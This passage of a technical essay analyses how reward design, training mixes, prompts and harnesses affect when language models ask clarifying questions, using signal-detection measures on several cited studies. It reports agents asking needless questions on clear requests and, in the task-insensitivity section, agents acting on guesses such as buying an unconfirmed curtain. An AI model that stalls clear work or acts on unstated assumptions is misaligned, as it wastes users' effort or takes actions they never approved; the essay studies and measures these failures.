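| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Final turn: right answer, wrong answer, another question | 1.0, −1.0, −2.0 |

The reward penalizes a pointless question heavily, by 0.8, but it penalizes an early answer by 2.0. Asking is therefore always safer for a model in doubt, and no training task gave it a reason to answer at once.

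On AskBench, their own test, the model answered 61.5% of 400 incomplete requests correctly, up from 33.2%, and kept asking after it had every detail in only 3.0% of them, up from 0.3%. On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, it asked questions on 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but also on 37.5% of the clear ones, up from none. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 17 vague and 8 clear instructions. If so, the model asked needlessly on three of the eight clear ones, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

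The estimate is tighter for complete exam questions. In a single reply, the trained model correctly answered 78.0% of the math questions and 93.6% of the medical ones, so it asked instead of answering on at most 22% and 6.4% of them. It seems to still treat exam questions as complete, but to have become more likely to ask when given open-ended instructions.

Zhao and colleagues treat the extra questions on clear instructions as a secondary efficiency issue and say that developers can adjust this tendency to suit their users. The obvious way to do that would be to add complete requests to the training set, but the reward would also have to change, because it currently deducts 2 points when a model answers a complete request immediately.

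Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used a mix that was nearly as lopsided, with 12 vague versions of each task for every precise one, so 92% were underspecified. The agent had to find the code behind a software bug or research a topic on the web, and a simulated user judged how much effort it would take to answer each question the agent asked. A question was low-effort if the answer was in the full task description, medium-effort if the user didn't know the answer, and high-effort if the user would have had to investigate. The reward added 0.05 when all the questions were low-effort, and subtracted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

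A preliminary experiment shows what the two parts did. The figures are averages per task.

| Reward | Questions asked | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions and more than two-thirds of the good ones. The small bonus restored some of the good questions but not the bad ones. Losing some of the good questions probably did little harm, since several easy questions about one bug may add little to each other, but the table doesn't show which ones.

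Training raised the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked questions from 50% to 100% for software and from 51% to 85% for research. Sun and colleagues report that it still rarely asked on precise tasks, which is surprising given that 92% of the training tasks were vague. The effort penalties don't explain this, because a question that a precise request already answers counts as low-effort and isn't penalized.

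Length is a more likely explanation. The vague software requests averaged 11 words and the precise ones 194, so an agent could easily tell them apart by length, in which case their ratio in the mix matters little. A 150-word request that lacks one important detail would be a much harder test, and neither half of this training set resembles it.

The simulator's measure of effort also differed from that of real people. In a study with 33 programmers and 100 bugs, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. But it asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model or GPT-5 did, and some participants complained that its questions were generic or excessive, or that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. Every session began with a short, vague message, so the study didn't test complete requests.

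### Setting the cost at run time

All these rewards fix the price of a question during training. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, wrote the price into the prompt instead, so that whoever runs the model can change it later. The reward was

answer score − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer),

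with the answer score on a scale from 0 to 100. In each training conversation, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5, and the model could see both numbers. It could answer, ask one question, or list answers to several readings. Two-thirds of the training questions from AmbigQA were ambiguous, after Berant and colleagues had discarded some of the clear ones, and half of those from PACIFIC were.

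For every question and pair of costs, they generated many conversations with simulated users who meant different things. They found the course of action with the highest average reward across those meanings, then trained the model on the best examples of it. Averaging guards against lucky guesses. When they instead kept the conversation with the highest reward, the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions after one round of training was −11.5, compared with 2.0 with averaging.

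Here is how often three models asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA at each penalty for asking. The two Gemini models, which are at least a year old, had only a prompt that explained the penalties.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

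Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, while the trained model asked fewer. The trained model also behaved sensibly at penalties between those it had trained on.

Its record on needless questions is mixed. The rates below are averages over all the costs.

| Dataset and model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, before training | 66.8% | 64.8% |
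| AmbigQA, after training | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PACIFIC, before training | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| PACIFIC, after training | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Asking carried no penalty in a third of the settings, so under this reward it was no mistake there to ask a question that might help. Even the best course of action in hindsight included asking for clarification on 20.0% of the clear questions in AmbigQA and 15.6% of those in PACIFIC. The comparison with CIGAsk, which reached 81.3% and 3.1% on PACIFIC from a similar Gemma model, is therefore less unfavorable than it looks. Berant and colleagues don't break the rates down by penalty and ambiguity together, so we can't tell whether a larger penalty removes the needless questions first.

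A developer can compensate for a wrong overall ratio of fully specified to underspecified tasks by stating a penalty for asking in the prompt. For example, suppose a model was trained on sales-report tasks, half of them underspecified, with many different penalties. To get a 10% threshold for asking when 16% of real requests need a question, the developer sets the penalty to 0.37. If users learn to name the client and the share of requests that need a question falls to 8%, the developer can raise the penalty to 0.56 without retraining the model.

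The mix still matters to some extent. If every training task leaves out the client, the model learns how large the penalty for asking must be before it should stop, but it may apply the same cutoff when the user has named Northwind. Only fully specified tasks can teach it to treat that case differently, whatever the penalty.

A single penalty for asking also can't correct two different imbalances. If 80% of the email tasks and 20% of the spreadsheet tasks in training are underspecified, but real email and spreadsheet tasks need questions equally often, the threshold odds for asking differ by a factor of 16 between the two, whatever the penalty. The developer could set a separate penalty for each kind of task, but would first have to notice the problem.

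Another limit is the model's judgment on individual requests. Berant and colleagues found that when raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the model asked, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. The overall ask rate can therefore fall by a reasonable amount while the model drops many questions it should still ask.

Someone also has to set the penalty for asking a question. Few users could say how many points a question must add to answer quality to be worth asking, and Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the penalty from users' behavior. Sun and colleagues used plain language for a similar purpose. Some of their simulated users wanted no questions at all, and the agent lost a full point for asking them anything. A real user could easily give such an instruction, but it would rule out important questions, such as which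 client should get the report, along with minor ones, such as which file format to use.

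## Testing whether the model asks at the right times

Because the same reward can produce very different false-ask rates in different models, a developer has to measure when the trained model asks. Many published tests lack either complete requests or hard negatives. A single accuracy figure can also hide unnecessary questions or failures to ask.

### Building the test

The test starts from source tasks that the model never saw in training. Each one becomes a small family of versions. For the sales report, the family could be:

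- the complete request, which names Northwind
- the same request without the file format, which is harmless to leave out
- the request without the client
- the request without the client, the quarter and the format
- the request without the client, after a conversation that makes clear it is Northwind

The last version is a hard negative, and a test needs hard negatives as much as a training set does. Without them, a developer can pick the wrong model. When He and colleagues removed the hard negatives from training, their model asked needlessly on 65% of the hard test questions. But on the ambiguous and easy questions alone, it was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the model trained on everything. A developer who tested only on those questions would have chosen the model that asks what "their" means even when it can mean only one thing.

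Some families should come from a domain that was absent from training, such as hotel bookings for a model trained on emails and spreadsheets. Changing only the subject is a fairly weak test if the same procedure produced both the training and test data, as with He and colleagues' banking and telecommunications questions. A new kind of gap is a harder test, because a model that has learned to notice missing recipients may not notice a missing unit of measurement or a missing approval.

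The model should attempt each version several times, with the same software, instructions and tools that real users will have, and a user simulator to answer its questions. For each attempt, the developer records whether the model asked before acting on a guess, whether the question was about the missing detail, and whether the task succeeded. More attempts without a user, as in *LHAW*, show whether a version really needs a question.

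Complete requests and hard negatives should make up the larger share of the test. With 400 of them, if the measured false-ask rate is 3.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.8%. If 16% of real requests need a question and the model asks on 81.3% of those, 92% of its questions would be useful at the low end of that range, but only 76% at the high end.

### Plotting when the model asks

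The most informative graph plots the ask rate against the expected loss from guessing. The table gives made-up ask rates for four models, using the losses worked out earlier for the sales report and a penalty of 0.1 per question.

| Missing details | Expected loss from guessing | Good model | Always asks | Never asks | Counts missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
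| Format | 0.01 | 3% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Format and quarter | 0.09 | 45% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Client | 0.75 | 97% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Format, quarter and client | 0.77 | 98% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The good model's curve starts near zero, climbs steeply around a loss of 0.1, where asking and guessing are about equally good, and then stays near 100%. A model that always asks produces a flat line at the top of the graph, and one that never asks produces one at the bottom. A flat line in the middle means the model asks at random. If the curve has the right shape but climbs at a loss of 0.02, the model can tell the tasks apart but asks too readily.

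The model that counts missing details produces a zigzag, which is easier to interpret on a second graph with the number of missing details on the horizontal axis. One line shows requests that lack an important detail, and the other shows requests that lack only unimportant ones. The two lines are far apart at every number for a good model, but rise together for a model that counts.

### Why a balanced test hides needless questions

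Developers often test on equal numbers of underspecified and fully specified tasks. That is a reasonable way to measure the needed-ask rate and the false-ask rate, because neither depends on the mix. The share of the model's questions that are needed does depend on it. With a needed-ask rate *H*, a false-ask rate *F* and a base rate π, that share is

π*H* ÷ [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*].

The table applies this to two models that Li and colleagues trained with CIGAsk.

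| Model | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate | Questions needed, base rate 50% | Questions needed, base rate 16% | Questions needed, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 77% | 39% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 96% | 83% | 58% |

On a balanced test, about three-quarters of Qwen's questions are useful, but most would be needless if only 16% of requests were underspecified. In 1,000 requests at that rate, Qwen would ask about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones, while Gemma would ask about 130 useful and 26 needless. Gemma would ask ten fewer useful questions but 192 fewer needless ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong guess is at least about 20 times as bad as a needless question.

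Accuracy has the same problem. On a balanced test, Qwen trained with both of CIGAsk's extra reward terms decides correctly whether to ask 80.7% of the time, compared with 79.8% without the information gain term. When only 16% of tasks need a question, accuracy falls to 76.1% with both terms and rises to 82.2% without the information gain term. A model that never asks would score 84%, higher than both.

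*CLARA* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about cancer genomics data, also argues against relying on a single accuracy figure. In its test with freely worded questions, a machine learning classifier was much more accurate than the system and interrupted users less. But the classifier missed one question whose answer depended on the interpretation, while the system missed none but interrupted users needlessly 13 times. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

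A developer can keep the balanced test, since it measures both rates efficiently, and then apply the formula with the base rate from real use.

### Separating recognition from willingness to ask

A model may have a high false-ask rate because it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, or because it tells them apart well but asks on slight evidence that a task is underspecified. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these causes. It uses the same pair of bell curves as the earlier estimates, one for the scores of underspecified tasks and one for the scores of fully specified tasks.

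The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion *c* is the position of the model's cutoff for asking, relative to the midpoint between the curves. The formulas are

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A model that can't tell the tasks apart has a d′ of 0. A positive *c* means reluctance to ask, and a negative one means eagerness.

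For Qwen2.5-7B with the full CIGAsk reward, *z*(87.3%) is 1.14 and *z*(26.0%) is −0.64, so d′ is 1.78 and *c* is −0.25. Without the bonus for asking at the right times, the rates are 17.1% and 3.6%, which give a d′ of 0.85 and a *c* of 1.37. The bonus therefore made the model much more willing to ask and roughly doubled its d′. The table also includes three other versions.

| Model and training | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate | d′ | *c* |
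|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 32.9% | 41.0% | −0.22 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, information gain without bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bonus without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | −0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, both | 81.3% | 3.1% | 2.76 | 0.49 |

The prompted model has a negative d′ because it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Adding the information gain to the bonus changed *c* but hardly changed d′. The test has only about 312 ambiguous questions, so chance could produce a difference of 0.1 in d′. Chance could not plausibly produce the difference between 0.85 and 1.78, although each figure comes from a single training run.

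The two numbers also give the ask threshold that the model actually follows. In odds, it is

[π/(1 − π)] × *e*^(*c* × d′).

For Qwen with both terms and a base rate of 16%, the odds are 0.19 × 0.64, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. This is close to the 10% threshold that suits the sales-report task. A developer with that target should address the 26.0% false-ask rate by raising d′, which calls for better matched pairs, more hard negatives and a check of the labels. Increasing the penalty for questions would make the model miss too many of the ones that matter.

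Gemma's threshold, by contrast, works out at about 42%, so it asks too rarely for the same target. If training moved the threshold to 10% without changing d′, Gemma would ask on about 94% of the ambiguous questions and 12% of the clear ones. Raising the share of underspecified tasks or lowering the penalty for asking should achieve that without new pairs.

A developer should calculate d′ separately for each kind of fully specified task. On He and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's d′ is 2.1 against easy clear questions and 1.5 against hard ones. If d′ is low for one kind of hard negative, the developer should add tasks of that kind to the training set. d′ and *c* should also be calculated separately for each domain. If d′ falls sharply on hotel bookings, the training tasks were too narrow, but if only *c* changes, the model still recognizes the gaps and the threshold needs adjusting for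 that domain.

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of questions and 1 to the number of tasks. The formulas also assume bell curves, which a developer can test by measuring both rates at several penalties for asking, or under several prompts that differ only in how much they encourage questions. If d′ changes a lot between them, either the assumption is wrong or the change in penalty or prompt affects more than the model's willingness to ask.

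### Ambig-SWE: prompts that change how often a model asks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) includes enough detail to apply this analysis to coding agents. The study used 500 software issues that human reviewers had judged complete, and GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each. An agent received either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success.

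The needed-ask and false-ask rates in the table come from the paper. The other two columns follow from the formulas.

| Model and instruction | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 2.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 43% | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% | 0.08 | −1.52 |
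| DeepSeek-V2, neutral | 69% | 30% | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V2, strong | 6% | 4% | 0.20 | 1.65 |

Llama asked at random under the neutral instruction and nearly always under the strong one, so the prompt changed only its willingness to ask. Its d′ was near zero, so no ratio of fully specified to underspecified tasks, and no penalty for asking, could make its questions useful. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, because the strong instruction made it better at recognizing vague issues and hardly changed its criterion for asking. DeepSeek-V2 asked far less when the prompt encouraged questions, and nobody has explained why.

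Claude Sonnet 3.5 shows how misleading accuracy can be. Its accuracy rose from 60% with the neutral instruction to 84% with the moderate one because the model became more willing to ask, not because it got better at judging when to ask. Its d′ was roughly 2.0 under both instructions. The neutral false-ask rate was zero, so I calculated d′ using the usual correction for zero rates, with about 250 issues of each kind.

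Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the three instructions. But when a different prompt required it to ask, it fixed significantly more of the vague issues than it did without asking. A model that never asks may therefore still be able to use answers.

These models are old now, and the test has some weaknesses. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalizes an agent that explores the code first and then asks about what it couldn't find. The summaries also leave out code snippets and error messages, so they look very different from the full issues. This makes untrained models' poor results more striking, but a model fine-tuned on such pairs could score well by noticing length. They also didn't check whether each summary needed a question, and some agents fixed vague issues by working harder.

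### Agents that carry on with a corrupted task

In *Ambig-SWE*, some agents were prompted to check for gaps. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when the instructions for a task they know well are incomplete or contradictory. The tasks were simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", a science task lost the rule for which box to choose, and a shopping request gained a second, conflicting size.

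Five models each ran 150 episodes per environment under three conditions: the full task, the corrupted task with permission to ask, and the corrupted task with no way to ask. The 6,750 episodes were matched in sets of three, one per condition, with the same starting state and goal. An agent that asked about a missing requirement received the original task.

| Model and environment | Success, full task | Success, corrupted, could ask | Success, corrupted, couldn't ask | Never asked when it could |
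|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, household | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, science | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shopping | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 72.0% | 53.3% | 47.3% | 56.0% |

Across all the models, agents asked nothing in 82.2% of the corrupted episodes in which they could ask. That figure overstates the failure, because many of the household tasks are hard negatives for a strong model. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked about them and lost almost nothing, since "kettle shelf" is clear enough to act on. On the science tasks, however, its success rate fell by almost 49 percentage points without questions, yet it asked in only about a fifth of the episodes where it could. In 62 cases it succeeded with the full task and failed with the corrupted one despite being able to ask, and in 59 of those it had asked nothing.

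Qwen3-8B asked in 44% of the household episodes but received the original task in only 29%, so some of its questions did not ask about what was missing. Counting questions alone would therefore overstate how well it asks. The published results for these episodes don't include ask rates for the fully specified tasks, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues replaced the whole task with "xxxx" at 400 points partway through episodes and collected ten responses at each point from each of five models. Only about 15% of the 20,000 responses asked what the task was. Whether a model acted depended largely on whether the earlier steps suggested a next one. For example, when an agent in the household environment had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the natural next step was to open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 1,037 of 1,040 responses at points like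 this, but in only 101 of 350 when it still had to choose an object or a destination. A test that leaves information out of only the opening request would miss this effect, so some test episodes should begin in the middle of a task.

The models often acted even when their reasoning mentioned that information was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shopping environment, and its reasoning acknowledged missing requirements in 920 of them. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated a goal, assumed that the gray curtain it had selected earlier was the right one, and bought it. A grader therefore has to score what the model does, not whether its reasoning mentions the gap.

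Fine-tuning can make this worse. The researchers replaced tasks with similar ones for which the original next action was wrong, then checked whether models took that action anyway. In the household environment, Ministral-8B took the wrong action 6.0% of the time before fine-tuning on successful episodes and 55.0% afterward. A developer should run the matched pairs before and after training, since a model that responds less to the request will also respond less to what is missing from it.

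### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that assembles the model's context and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete and six underspecified versions, and each agent attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions. GPT-5.5 identified the runs that contained a request for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels.

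The results give a rough version of the graph of ask rate against loss:

| What was unclear | Drop in success from the complete version (percentage points) | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint missing | 76.5 | 4.9% |
| Goal missing | 64.0 | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 57.1 | 15.6% |
| Goal ambiguous | 51.6 | 13.2% |
| Context ambiguous | 48.7 | 11.7% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 42.8 | 5.8% |

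Agents asked more often when the missing information did more damage, except when it was a constraint. This is partly because a run that stopped to wait for an answer counted as unfinished, so asking could itself add to the measured damage. Missing constraints did the most damage and prompted the fewest questions, but the agents had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. In one of these tasks, the request told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", and using it broke the hidden rule. Tasks that give no hint of the gap are a poor test of whether a model notices missing information.

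The harness affected the ask rate more than the model did, but nearly all of the variation across harnesses came from one, NullClaw. Averaged over the underspecified versions, ask rates had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. Without NullClaw, the standard deviations are 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models, so the finding doesn't hold for harnesses in general. Still, changing the harness can greatly change how often a model asks. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% with NullClaw and 19.4% with OpenClaw.

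NullClaw also raised the request rate on complete tasks, by 6.3 points over the average of the other three harnesses. If agents in those harnesses asked on about 2% of complete tasks, a shift in the criterion of roughly 0.7 would explain the whole difference, with no change in d′. The 2% is a guess, but the example shows how a harness could make agents more willing to ask without changing how well they recognize underspecified tasks.

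A threshold learned in training may therefore hold only for the harness used in training. If Qwen2.5-7B, with its threshold of about 11%, moved to a harness that shifted its criterion by the same amount, it would start asking at a probability of about 4%, and its false-ask rate would rise from 26% to about 51% with the same weights. *AM-Bench* didn't test models trained to a particular threshold, and such training might make the threshold vary less between harnesses. Until someone checks, it seems sensible to train in the harness or harnesses that users will have, and to repeat the test whenever a harness, its instructions or its tools change. If the model has learned to follow a penalty for asking that is stated in its prompt, the developer can set a different penalty for each harness instead of retraining.
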